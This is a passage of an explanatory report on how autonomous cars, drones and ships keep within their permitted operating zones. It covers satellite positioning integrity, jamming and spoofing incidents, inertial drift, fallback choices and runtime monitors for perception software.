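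Courts have begun to hold Tesla partly responsible for crashes. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon. The driver had reached down for his phone with his foot on the accelerator. At the trial in 2025, lawyers for the victims argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on roads like that one. The jury assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla, which had to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages. Tesla blamed the driver and said it would appeal.

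### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars were still inside their mapped area, but several stopped at junctions where the signals were out and blocked traffic. The company suspended service that evening and resumed it the next day.

Waymo explained in a blog post that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited too long in the road.

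A small shortage of staff can cause long delays, even if the same staff could easily handle a single broken signal. Suppose cars send 20 requests a minute and the staff can answer 15. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and a new request takes ten minutes to reach the front of the queue.

It is therefore hard to say whether the cars had left their domain. If the domain included dark signals, they were inside it, but their ability to cross those signals depended on quick answers from a person, which were no longer coming. A better description of the domain would include the longest wait for remote help that the system can tolerate. Officials have begun to consider this. A British paper from October 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, suggests possible requirements for how a system should perform when expected remote support doesn't arrive.

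Waymo said it would improve its emergency plans and give its cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. If the cars asked for confirmation less often, they would cause fewer blockages, but some of those requests presumably prevented mistakes. The company could also tell cars to park as soon as a power cut spreads, before they reach those junctions. It would lose some fares and strand some passengers, but cars parked at the kerb would not hold up fire engines.

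The two cases need different remedies. A map of road types could have kept Autopilot off the Florida highways. A map of the service area was useless in San Francisco because the power cut changed conditions across the whole area at once. Every car needed help at the same time, whereas a private car would have had its own driver.

### Adding a city or a season

The areas where robotaxis operate change every few months. By early 2026, Waymo carried passengers in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami. Its Bay Area zone covered about 260 square miles, from San Francisco to San Jose, and its Miami zone began with about 60. Amazon's Zoox served parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco, Tesla ran a service in Austin, and Baidu operated in Wuhan and other Chinese cities.

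To add a city, Waymo first has human drivers map the streets, then tests its cars with a specialist behind the wheel. Employees ride in the cars without a driver before the public does. In California, the company also needs approval from the state's motor vehicle department for the larger operating domain and from its utilities commission for the passenger service.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) describes a proposal for the UN's guidance under which a company could add an area without changing the system's operational design domain (ODD) if conditions there fell within the ODD's existing bounds. If the traffic laws or local driving behaviour differed from what the system had been shown to handle, the company would have to amend the safety case. Expanding to a second dry American suburb might therefore require little new evidence, while moving from California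 to London, where cars drive on the left, would require a lot.

Weather is harder to add to a vehicle's permitted conditions, because a company can't control when it snows. Waymo has driven in places such as Michigan's Upper Peninsula to collect winter data. But if a city has ten days of heavy snow a year and 20 test cars each drive 200 kilometres on each of those days, they cover 40,000 kilometres. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 130 million kilometres, so this is far too little driving to estimate the risk of death. Developers have to rely on simulations and on data about more common problems, such as skids and missed pedestrians, and should limit the first snow services to slow streets.

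### Ships

The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, has drafted a code that sets similar limits for autonomous cargo ships. It calls the permitted conditions an *operational envelope* and requires a *fallback state* for a ship that can't stay within them. A human master remains responsible for the ship but doesn't have to be on board. The agency scheduled a voluntary version for adoption in May 2026 and plans for a mandatory one to take effect in January 2032.

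A car can usually stop within a few hundred metres and stay where it is. A large ship may need several kilometres to stop, and then it drifts. If its engines fail 5 kilometres from a rocky coast and the wind pushes it towards land at 1 knot, it will run aground in under three hours. Dropping anchor works only in fairly shallow water, and in a busy strait it may be safer to keep moving slowly. The ship therefore needs a different fallback for each part of its voyage.

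## Can a machine know its position well enough to obey a boundary?

An autonomous ship that needs a different fallback for each part of its voyage must know which part it is in. A delivery drone near an airport and a driverless taxi at the edge of its service area also need to know where they are. Most machines determine their position mainly by satellite.

### From signals to a position

Each navigation satellite broadcasts the time and its own location. The signal travels at the speed of light, so a receiver can calculate its distance from the satellite if it knows how long the signal took to arrive. A delay of 70 milliseconds means a distance of about 21,000 kilometres.

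A receiver with a perfect clock would need only three such distances. But small receivers have cheap clocks, and an error of a millionth of a second changes every distance by 300 metres. The receiver therefore uses a fourth satellite to solve for its clock error along with its three coordinates.

Under an open sky, an ordinary satellite-navigation receiver is usually right to within a few metres. It is less accurate among tall buildings, partly because they hide many of the satellites. Those still visible tend to be overhead or in line with the street, so the receiver can measure its position along the street fairly well but its position across the street poorly. Many boundaries run along streets, so the position across the street is often the one that matters.

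Buildings also reflect signals. A signal that reaches a drone only after bouncing off a tower may travel 60 metres further than the direct path. The receiver then overestimates its distance from the satellite by 60 metres, which can move the estimated position into the next street. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026), a study of ship positions, puts the errors from reflections at typically a few metres and at most a few hundred metres. Receivers that use several satellite systems, such as GPS and Europe's Galileo, have more signals to choose from, but some of these will be reflections too.

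### Accuracy and integrity

*Accuracy* describes typical errors. According to the textbook chapter *GNSS Integrity and Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM)*, accuracy figures usually cover between 50% and 95% of cases. A receiver accurate to 5 metres 95% of the time can be off by more than 5 metres for three minutes in every hour, and the figure puts no limit on how large those errors can be.

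*Integrity* is the assurance that a positioning system will give a warning when its error is too large. The European Space Agency describes it as a criterion for deciding in real time whether to use the system. A geofence needs integrity more than accuracy, because a drone whose position estimate is usually within 2 metres can still cross a runway when the estimate is 200 metres off.

Aviation engineers use three quantities to express this:

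- The *alert limit* is the largest position error that the task can tolerate.
- The *protection level* is a distance that the system calculates during operation. The true position should lie within that distance of the estimated one, except with some very small probability. EGNOS, Europe's system for correcting and checking GPS, publishes separate horizontal and vertical levels.
- The *integrity risk* is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit while the system still declares its position usable and gives no effective warning in time. *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (2026) calls the longest permitted delay before that warning the *time-to-alert*.

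The machine can never measure its actual position error, since that requires its true position. It can only compare the protection level with the alert limit.

A receiver can estimate the protection level by checking its satellites against each other. With six satellites, for example, it can calculate its position six more times, leaving out a different satellite each time. If one of those positions is far from the rest, the satellite left out of that calculation is probably faulty. The protection level also depends on how many satellites are visible and where they are in the sky.

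### Forty metres from the line

Suppose a drone is flying at 7.5 metres a second straight towards a line it may not cross, and estimates that the line is 40 metres away. With the same reaction time, braking and wind allowance as in the earlier geofence example, it needs about 22 metres to stop. That leaves 18 metres for position error, which is the alert limit.

If the protection level is 12 metres, the drone may continue for only 6 more metres, which takes less than a second. The alert limit shrinks as it approaches the line, so the drone has to start braking when it is 22 + 12 = 34 metres away.

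If a tower hides several satellites and the protection level rises to 25 metres, the drone must not continue at this speed, even if its actual error is only 3 metres. It could instead slow to 2 metres a second, at which it needs about 8 metres to stop. That raises the alert limit to 32 metres, so the drone could continue until it was 33 metres from the line.

*Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* (2026) applies the same rule to a receiver working between tall buildings. The system marks its position as unavailable for the task once the protection level reaches the alert limit, even though it still has an estimate. It also gives a milder warning when its internal checks disagree but the protection level is still acceptable. A geofenced vehicle could slow down when it receives that warning.

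An alarm that warns of a position error can come too late to keep a drone inside its boundary. For one common kind of satellite-guided landing, aviation standards allow up to 6 seconds between the horizontal error exceeding 40 metres and the alert. A drone flying at 7.5 metres per second travels 45 metres in that time, so it could cross the boundary before the alarm sounds.

The same standards allow an integrity risk of about 2 in 10 million per landing. If a fleet of drones approached boundaries 100,000 times a day at that risk, it would have a dangerous error without a timely warning about once every 50 days. Whether that is acceptable depends on what lies beyond the boundary. *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026), a survey of positioning for vehicles, therefore derives the permitted risk from an analysis of what could go wrong and how serious the consequences would be.

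### Jamming and spoofing

Jamming leaves a receiver with no position or a poor one, which software can usually detect. Spoofing is more dangerous because the receiver still appears to work. *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association IATA, warns that false positions sometimes appear without a cockpit alert. Receivers usually calculate a protection level, a bound on their position error, by assuming that only a few signals are faulty at once. Spoofing can break that assumption, so a receiver may calculate a small protection level around a false position.

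GPS interference has become common. IATA's data, which aircraft record automatically, show 28.1 GPS losses per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. These figures count lost signals, and IATA is still developing a measure of spoofing. Sweden and five neighbouring countries reported that Russian interference disrupted nearly 123,000 flights in the first four months of 2025, according to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming*. In April, the interference affected more than 27% of the region's flights. On 25 November 2026, EASA listed 43 affected airspace regions for the previous week, from Helsinki to Yangon.

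The effects can last long after an aircraft leaves the area. In IATA's sample of about 370,000 flights, a significant number of receivers took more than 30 minutes to recover, which is longer than many small drones can fly. A workshop presentation published by ICAO (2026) covered 397 transatlantic flights that had encountered spoofing over the Black Sea. About 74% were broadcasting a good position again once they left the area, but around 10% were still reporting the worst possible position quality when they reached the Atlantic.

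The presentation uses a generous standard for a "good" position, which is level 7 or higher on aviation's quality scale of 0 to 11. Level 7 allows an uncertainty of about 370 metres, which is fine for an airliner over the ocean but is 20 times the alert limit of the drone in the example.

Raymaker and colleagues analysed position reports from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They looked for movements that no ship could make, such as speeds above 60 knots or jumps of more than 5 kilometres, and then for places where many ships showed such movements together. They found 31 persistent hotspots, and at least 22 of these had strong evidence of spoofing. They counted 17,936 episodes, which had a median length of 40 minutes and affected 2,663 vessels, fewer than 1% of the total.

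The method misses any displacement under 5 kilometres, so the true number is probably higher. This gap is serious for geofences, because the study would miss a false shift of 200 metres, which could put a drone on the wrong side of an airport fence.

One hotspot was in the Gulf of Mexico, where nobody had publicly reported spoofing before. In the worst month there, spoofing affected 13 vessels under the study's strict criteria and 1,196 under its loose ones, so its extent is very uncertain. Still, operators flying drones to oil platforms can't assume that signals are reliable over empty water.

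### What investigators have established

People often blame accidents on GPS interference before anyone has shown that it was the cause. On 14 May 2026, an air ambulance crashed into the Capitan Mountains in New Mexico at a quarter past midnight, killing two pilots and two nurses. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) establishes that the US military was jamming GPS in the area and that the pilots, along with those of three other aircraft, reported losing GPS. The military stopped when air traffic control asked it to. The pilots then reported that they could see Ruidoso, their destination, and received clearance to approach it by sight. At about ten past midnight, a supervisor told the military it could resume jamming. The plane hit the mountain five minutes later, on a night with no moonlight.

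The report does not name a cause. According to Stars and Stripes (2026), the NTSB said in August that it had not yet determined the cause or any contributing factors, though Gabe Vasquez, a local congressman, wrote that military technology "definitely had a role to play" in the flight path. A former airline pilot quoted by Funk (2026), in *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*, argued that losing GPS should not by itself cause a crash, since pilots can navigate by ground beacons or by sight. The final report is due in 2027.

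The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah in May 2025 and stayed there for more than five weeks. Schuler (2025) reports in *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* that Pole Star Global, a commercial ship-tracking company, concluded that false signals had misled the crew. Raymaker and colleagues found the same pattern of false tracks at the same place five months earlier, which makes spoofing a likely explanation. But ship-tracking data can't show what the crew were looking at or whether they checked the radar, and the owner had not publicly confirmed the cause when Inside GNSS published *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*.

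The case for blaming interference is weaker still in the collision of two tankers, the *Adalynn* and the *Front Eagle*, near the Strait of Hormuz in June 2025. Interference was widespread there at the time, but the United Arab Emirates' energy ministry blamed a misjudgement aboard one of the vessels (MarineLink, *UAE Cites "Navigational Error" as Crash Cause Near Strait of Hormuz*, 2025).

### Counting from the last known position

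A machine that loses its satellite signal can still estimate its position from its own movement. Inertial sensors measure its acceleration and rotation, and a computer adds up the acceleration to get speed, then adds up the speed to get distance. This method can't be jammed because it needs no outside signal, but small measurement errors are also added up twice, so the position estimate gets worse over time.

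In the simplest model, a constant acceleration error *a* produces a position error of ½*at*² after *t* seconds. If the error is 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, then:

- after one minute, ½ × 0.01 × 60² = 18 metres
- after ten minutes, ½ × 0.01 × 600² = 1,800 metres

The drone 40 metres from the line had an alert limit of 18 metres. Even if it knew its position perfectly when it lost the satellite signals and then hovered at the edge of what its limit allowed, its protection level would reach 18 metres in a minute. If it started with a protection level of 12 metres, the remaining 6 metres would last about 35 seconds.

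A sensor with a hundredth of the error would take ten minutes to drift 18 metres, but such sensors are expensive and often too heavy for a small drone. The model also leaves out errors in measuring rotation. If the computer's estimate of which way is down is off by just 0.06 degrees, it counts a little of gravity as sideways acceleration, which produces the same error of 0.01 metres per second squared. Over longer periods, the change in gravity's direction around the Earth limits some of the growth in position error. Airliners can cross an ocean with inertial systems that typically drift by a mile or two an hour, but that is too much drift to keep a drone out of a park.

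Inertial sensors are also useful while the satellites still work. If the satellite position jumps 500 metres in a second and the accelerometers have measured no such movement, the computer should reject the jump. A discrepancy of a few metres is harder to interpret, because either source could be wrong.

Ships use a simpler method, *dead reckoning*, which updates the last known position from speed and heading. The result can look convincing, as it did on the passenger ferry *Marco Polo* in October 2023. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's final report, *MARCO POLO* (2025), found no sign of GPS disruption. At two in the morning, an old software fault in one of the ship's two receivers reset its date to March 2004. The navigation display rejected that receiver's signal, sounded an alarm and switched to dead reckoning. The crew acknowledged the alarm and continued sailing.

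The display calculated the ferry's position as if wind and current were pushing it two degrees to the right, when they were pushing it two to three degrees to the left. Over two hours at about 17 knots, an error of four to five degrees puts the calculated position off by roughly 5 kilometres. The ferry passed on the wrong side of an island and ran aground twice while the display still showed it on its planned route. After the second grounding, the master told rescuers that he was drifting in water 30 metres deep. The ferry leaked at least 49 cubic metres of heavy fuel oil.

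The second GPS receiver had worked correctly all night, and the radar had recorded the ship's true passage between the island and the mainland. The investigators blamed the crew's reliance on one method and inadequate procedures for navigating after the loss of GPS. An autonomous ship with the same equipment would need software that compared these position sources and widened its protection level with every minute of dead reckoning.

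### Matching the world to a map

To stop the drift, a machine has to compare its surroundings with a map. A camera can match buildings, roads and fields to stored satellite images. In February 2021, NASA's Perseverance rover used this method to land on Mars, which has no navigation satellites. It compared pictures from its descent with a map made from orbit, and landed about 5 metres from the spot its computer had chosen. Matching is harder on Earth, where leaves, traffic and roadworks change the scene. Fog can hide the ground, snow can change its appearance, and open water has no landmarks to match.

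There has also been no good way to calculate how wrong a camera-based position might be. A system that is usually right to within 5 metres may occasionally confuse two similar streets, and you can't tell from its average error when this has happened. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) adapts the satellite method to cameras, so an aircraft can calculate a protection level from the points it recognises in an image and compare it with an alert limit. Until such bounds have a long record of reliability in real weather, a camera is better used to check another system than as the only evidence of which side of a boundary a drone is on.

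In terrain matching, an aircraft measures its height above the ground with radar and finds its position by comparing the profile of the hills and valleys beneath it with an elevation map. Cruise missiles have navigated this way for decades. The method works at night and through cloud, but poorly over plains and not at all over the sea.

The Earth's magnetic field also varies slightly from place to place, including over water. In flight trials published in 2025, the Australian company Q-CTRL measured these variations with very sensitive magnetometers and matched them to a map. Its best final error was 22 metres, or 0.006% of the distance flown, which implies a flight of roughly 370 kilometres. Errors were up to 46 times smaller than those of a high-grade inertial system, but even the best error was larger than the 18 metres that the drone in the example could tolerate.

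Navigating by the stars is much less precise. In 2024, Samuel Teague and Javaan Chahl of the University of South Australia reported that a small fixed-wing drone had used images of the night sky to find its position to within about 4 kilometres. That could be accurate enough to keep a drone from entering the wrong country, but it is too imprecise to keep one out of an airport.

### Beacons and signed signals

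Radio beacons on the ground are much closer than satellites, so their signals are stronger and harder to drown out. Airliners can calculate their position from the distances to two beacons. According to a plan by EASA and the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, reproduced in RNTF's *European Aviation Action Plan for GNSS Interference*, such beacons are the main backup for satellite navigation in European aviation, but nobody has shown that they can meet the most demanding precision requirements that satellites can. EASA maintains that aircraft can operate safely without satellites, though with some disruption. Beacons are less useful to a delivery drone flying 60 metres up, because hills and buildings block many of the signals that an airliner can receive.

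The British government wants international approval for ships to use eLoran, a system of powerful low-frequency transmitters, according to *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) from RNTF, a group that campaigns for backups to GPS. Britain has also told the shipping industry to practise navigating without satellites, according to Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026).

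Authenticated signals help protect against spoofing. Civilian GPS signals generally carry no proof of their origin. Since July 2025, Galileo has offered a free service that adds a kind of digital signature to its navigation messages, so a suitable receiver can reject forged ones. The signature doesn't fully protect the signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate its distance from the satellite, and it doesn't protect against jamming.

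A backup is only useful if it doesn't fail along with the main system. The Royal Institute of Navigation surveyed more than 300 captains and over 100 experts, and found that many ships' radars, radios, speed logs and clocks take data from the satellite receiver even when they don't need it for their main function (summarized in GPS World's *RIN report*). An engineer who counts the radar and the speed log as two independent backups may therefore have none during a jamming attack.

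### When the boundary is in the wrong place

All these methods locate the machine, but they don't correct errors in the mapped boundary, and a protection level doesn't include those errors. If the drone has a protection level of 12 metres and the boundary on its map could be off by up to 10 metres, it has to allow for 22 metres in total, which is more than its alert limit of 18 metres.

Wrong coordinates can cause far larger errors. Someone who types 51 degrees 30 minutes as 51.30 degrees moves the boundary about 22 kilometres, because 30 minutes is half a degree. Two maps may use different reference systems. The brass line that marks zero longitude at Greenwich is about 100 metres from zero longitude on a GPS receiver. If a surveyor draws a zone in one system and loads it into a drone that uses another, the whole zone can shift by that much, and checks of the drone's position won't reveal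 the error. Flying a test drone along the boundary, or having a second person compare it with a recent aerial photograph, would catch most such mistakes.

Information can also be missing or unclear. The Australian research ship *Nuyina* briefly ran aground off Heard Island in October 2025, close to an area of uncharted seafloor, according to preliminary findings in MarineLink's *Final Report News* (2026). Software should treat a blank on the chart as unknown depth, not as deep water. Swedish investigators of the *Marco Polo* found that international sailing directions didn't clearly state that ships must take a pilot in the sound where the ferry went off course. A programmer who relied on those directions might have left out the pilotage zone.

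Maps built into drones go out of date, as the British regulator warned. The simplest protection is an expiry date that the drone checks before take-off. This works for permanent zones, which authorities usually publish well in advance, but not for temporary ones, which may appear during the flight. If a drone travels at 15 metres a second and downloads changes every ten minutes, it can fly 9 kilometres on an outdated map. The airspace over El Paso, Texas, closed abruptly in February 2026, according to Rep. Vasquez's office, and a drone already in the air would have needed a working link to receive the update.

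Even a notice that arrives on time can be too broad to help. AOPA says American notices about military jamming are distributed inconsistently, but the pilots of the New Mexico air ambulance did receive one. It warned that GPS might be unavailable within 240 nautical miles of the test range at 10,000 feet, an area of about 620,000 square kilometres, larger than France. An operator who grounded drones for every notice that broad would rarely fly in New Mexico, but ignoring the notices would mean having no warning when jamming did disrupt GPS.

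### What to do when unsure

A cautious designer might tell the machine to assume it is in the strictest zone it could be in. This works when the machine can safely do nothing. MarineLink's *Fugro Arms Survey Fleet Against GPS Jamming After $28M Earnings Hit* (2026) reports that survey ships belonging to the Dutch company Fugro sometimes can't work in the Gulf when jamming blocks their navigation. The jamming and other disruption from the Iran war have reduced the company's earnings by €25 million in 2026, but starting a survey a week late doesn't endanger anyone. A loitering munition that can't tell whether it has left its permitted area should likewise not attack, because losing a target is usually much better than hitting a village.

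The same rule can be dangerous for a machine moving among others. Suppose a self-driving car can't tell whether it is on a motorway with a 110 km/h limit or the service road beside it, which has a 50 km/h limit. If the car is on the motorway but assumes it is on the service road and slows to 50, traffic travelling at the motorway limit gains on it at 60 km/h. A better response is to match the surrounding traffic while looking for a sign or junction that shows which road it is on.

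Aircraft have another difficulty, because stopping may not take them out of a forbidden area. If a drone that might be inside a no-fly zone lands at once, it could come down in the middle of it. A drone that is unsure which of two zones it is in also can't always follow the stricter rule, because the rules may conflict. If a nature reserve requires drones to stay above 100 metres and the heliport next door requires them to stay below 60, no altitude obeys both.

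Designers can avoid much of this by treating each action separately. A delivery drone that is unsure of its position can refuse to release its parcel, as if it were over a crowd, while it continues flying towards a landing site that it chose before take-off. The direction a drone takes matters as much as the decision to leave. If the drone in the example turns around 40 metres from the line and flies directly away at 7.5 metres a second, its distance from the line initially grows faster than its inertial position error. With the acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared, the position error would take about 25 minutes to exceed that distance. If the drone stayed where it was, this would happen within a minute.

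A drone that has to land because it has lost its position needs a landing site in a direction that doesn't lead into another restricted zone. A single jammer can affect a whole fleet, so there must be enough sites for every drone that might need one. If 50 drones over a town all land immediately, and each landing has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting somebody, the chance that at least one person is hit is about 5%.

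Stopping a weapon when its position is uncertain also gives an enemy an easy way to disable it. If jamming stops every autonomous munition from attacking, armies will jam, and the munition's owner will be tempted to remove the limit or let the weapon rely on a poor position estimate. Fugro is fitting antennas and software that filter out jamming so that its ships can keep working. On a weapon, the same equipment would also protect civilians, because commanders would have less reason to switch off a limit that rarely interfered with the weapon's use.

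## Can a machine recognise a zone that no map shows?

A drone's position, even when accurate to the centimetre, doesn't show whether a crowd has gathered on the quay below. If the crowd is there for a planned regatta, the authorities can close the quay in advance and send the drone an update. They can't do this for a snow squall, or for families leaving a village under fire, because these begin before anybody reports them. In such contextual zones, the machine depends on its own sensors and runtime monitor.

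### What a monitor can check

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by whether they examine the operating conditions, the sensor input, or the perception software itself.

A *condition monitor* compares measurements with written limits. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) sets such limits for a self-parking car. Rain counts as heavy from 7.7 millimetres an hour, and the worst class of fog starts when visibility falls below 60 metres. Engineers can read these rules, test them and show them to a regulator.

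A condition monitor misses anything that nobody listed or that the machine has no sensor for. It also handles combinations of conditions badly. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that experts can often give a sensible range for one quantity, but can hardly define in advance how several interact, especially when weather is involved. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance tried to learn the combinations from simulated drives. Two of the resulting rules conflict, though a person reading them can spot this. With the same light, fog and sun, one rule puts the car outside its permitted conditions above about 44 kilometres an hour, while another puts it back inside them above about 57 if there isn't too much rain.

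Christensen and colleagues build the limits from recorded data instead. They compare a new condition with each recorded safe condition and give it a score between 0 and 1, which falls with distance. If two records produce scores of 0.5 and 0.4, the combined score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, and the machine may operate if the combined score reaches a set threshold. This method captures combinations that an expert would overlook, but only among quantities that somebody recorded.

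A camera could also supply the measurements. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested whether general-purpose models that take images and text could name 232 road features and conditions, using ten pictures of each. Their classification test measured how often a model named the main feature in a picture, but not how often it reported something that wasn't there. It therefore can't show how often a taxi would stop because a model wrongly reported snow.

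A *familiarity monitor* tests whether sensor input resembles the perception software's training data. Researchers call unfamiliar input *out-of-distribution*. The monitor needs no list of dangers, so it might flag a flooded underpass even if developers never anticipated one. It may also flag a harmless bus because its colour is unusual.

Danger that looks familiar is a worse problem. Black ice can look like wet tarmac, and a market awning looks the same from above whether it covers 200 people or none. The training data may contain thousands of pictures of wet tarmac and awnings, so nothing in the new image is unusual.

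A *self-check* examines the perception software and may use its confidence scores, disagreement between several versions of it, or unusual activity inside the network. It can catch mistakes on ordinary input, but it fails when the software gives a wrong prediction high confidence. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes this danger and the opposite one, in which correct predictions have such low confidence that the vehicle stops needlessly. Comparing several versions doesn't always help, because networks trained on the same pictures can make the same mistake.

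### Three monitors on a landing approach

Dario and colleagues tried one monitor of each kind on software that finds the runway in a picture taken from an approaching aircraft. They trained the software on synthetic images made with Google Earth, after removing more than a third of the original 12,212 because they were outside the permitted approach. They then tested it on 2,212 images of 79 runways that were not in the training set. In about 20% of these images, the software missed the runway, placed it inaccurately or marked something else.

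The condition monitor compared the aircraft's position and angles with the permitted approach, which begins 3 nautical miles from the runway. It had no weather data. The familiarity monitor measured four properties of each image, such as brightness and the number of edges, and rejected images with extreme values. The self-check compared activity near the network's output with the activity recorded during correct detections. The table gives rates calculated from the published results.

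| Monitor | Mistakes caught | Mistakes missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 23% | 77% | 20% |
| Familiarity | 20% | 80% | 19% |
| Self-check | 20% | 80% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 52% | 39% |

Rejecting a fifth of the images at random would catch about a fifth of the mistakes. The condition and familiarity monitors did barely better than that, while the self-check did almost twice as well as chance. The three together caught more mistakes, but only about a quarter of the rejected images contained one.

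The comparison is a little unfair to the condition monitor. When an aircraft is outside the permitted approach but the software still finds the runway, the study counts the monitor's rejection as a false alarm, although rejection would be correct for a zone limit. But these cases also show that staying inside the written conditions is weak evidence that the software is working.

In a second test, the researchers added fog, blur, noise or excess brightness to the images. In the thickest fog, the familiarity monitor caught 96% of the mistakes but also rejected 94% of the correct results, leaving almost no results to use. With moderate *frosted blur*, which imitates a view through frosted glass, it caught fewer than one in six mistakes and rejected 22% of the correct results. The blurred images apparently still had ordinary brightness, colour and edges.

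In the strongest noise, the software made mistakes on 82% of images, and the self-check caught only 6% of those mistakes. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many usable images for safety-critical systems. Their monitors were deliberately simple, so better ones may do much better, but it is still worrying that the self-check did worst when it was needed most.

### Noise and obstacles on the road

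*Lost in Fog* (2026) tests a self-check on a model that plans a car's path and explains its driving in writing. The researchers disturbed the camera images, and the check raised an alarm if the explanation changed. They counted the outcome as unsafe if the planned path moved by more than 5 metres. They used 1,996 samples for each kind of disturbance.

Under severe noise, the monitor flagged 63.3% of the unsafe outcomes, but also 27.1% of the safe ones. The model often kept producing a fluent explanation while its planned path went wrong. The monitor also needs a clean copy of the same image for comparison, which a car in real fog doesn't have, and the study doesn't present it as ready for the road.

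Results for obstacles on the road look far better. *LARAD* (2026) reports a detector that, when set to catch 95% of obstacle pixels on a public benchmark, wrongly flags only 0.07% of the other pixels. However, *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) points out that this benchmark scores only the road area and leaves out surroundings such as buildings, trees and sky. A car that processes the whole image could brake for false alarms that the benchmark doesn't count. The result is still good evidence that detection works when the task is narrow and the background is simple.

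### What no monitor can learn

Some failures would remain even with a perfect training procedure. Zhen Fang and colleagues published the first theorems on this in 2022. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) proves that in several cases no method can learn to detect unfamiliar input reliably.

In this theory, a learner sees examples of familiar input but none of the unfamiliar input it will have to reject. If unfamiliar input arrives with probability α, the learner's error is

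(1 − α) × share of familiar input rejected + α × share of unfamiliar input accepted.

A machine can't avoid all errors if the same image can come from inside or outside the zone. For example, if shiny tarmac in a picture is sometimes wet and sometimes icy, any rule based on the picture alone will sometimes be wrong.

Learning to tell familiar input from unfamiliar input can be impossible even when the two never overlap. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves this, which disproves a conjecture by Fang's group. Suppose a taxi's training data contains rain of up to 5 millimetres an hour. The true limit might be 5.1 or 8, and the data fits both.

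Other proven results are more encouraging. If familiar and unfamiliar input are separated by a minimum gap, a method exists that learns to tell them apart. If the familiar input also lies within a region of known maximum size, engineers can state in advance how many examples are enough for a given accuracy. Without that second condition, the method still works with enough examples, but no single number is enough for every case, which makes it hard to plan a test programme.

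Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data often has convenient properties like these. That is plausible for a cow on a railway line, which looks very different from an empty track. But the gap has to exist in what the sensor records, and engineers can't confirm it for conditions they have never recorded. An ordinary camera may record no gap between ice and water.

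### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when the forbidden conditions are rare. Suppose a fleet of taxis drives 10,000 road segments, of which 100 are outside the permitted conditions. A monitor catches 95% of these and raises a false alarm on 2% of the rest:

- real alarms: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- misses: 100 − 95 = 5
- false alarms: 0.02 × 9,900 = 198

The fleet gets 293 alarms, and 95, about a third, are real. If only ten segments were outside the permitted conditions, about one alarm in 22 would be real. A remote operator who had just dismissed 20 false alarms might well dismiss a real one too.

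By the error formula above, this monitor is wrong on 203 segments out of 10,000. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be wrong on only 100, so having no monitor would score better. That ranking is absurd if a miss can kill somebody and a false alarm causes a delay of a few minutes. The monitor prevents 95 misses but raises 198 false alarms, so it is worth using if a miss does more than about twice as much harm as a false alarm. This is usually the case, but it may not be if the taxi responds to each alarm by stopping in the fast lane.

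The same arithmetic explains why at least 79% of alarms in *Lost in Fog* were correct under every disturbance. Given the monitor's catch and false-alarm rates under severe noise, its alarms could be that accurate only if about 60% or more of the outcomes were unsafe. If 1% were unsafe, as on a fairly ordinary drive, about one in 43 of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of software that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. It scores 94% on a test set with nine cats for every dog, and 86% if the proportions are reversed. Similarly, a snow monitor that works well on heavy snow and poorly on thin ice will score higher in a city with more heavy snow.

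Many studies avoid choosing a threshold by reporting *AUROC*. For a zone monitor, this is the probability that a randomly chosen forbidden case gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen permitted one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. But a machine in use needs a threshold at which it stops. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compares detectors on nine kinds of disturbance. For one kind, a detector with a higher AUROC than another also had more false alarms when both were set to catch 95% of cases. Buyers should therefore ask for misses and false alarms at the threshold the machine will use.

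### Looking again with the same camera

Looking several times reduces misses less than it would if the errors were independent, because the reason for a miss often lasts. If each look missed 5% of forbidden segments and the errors were independent, all five looks would miss only about 3 in 10 million. But ice or a crowd under an awning that is hidden in the first picture is often still hidden in the fifth.

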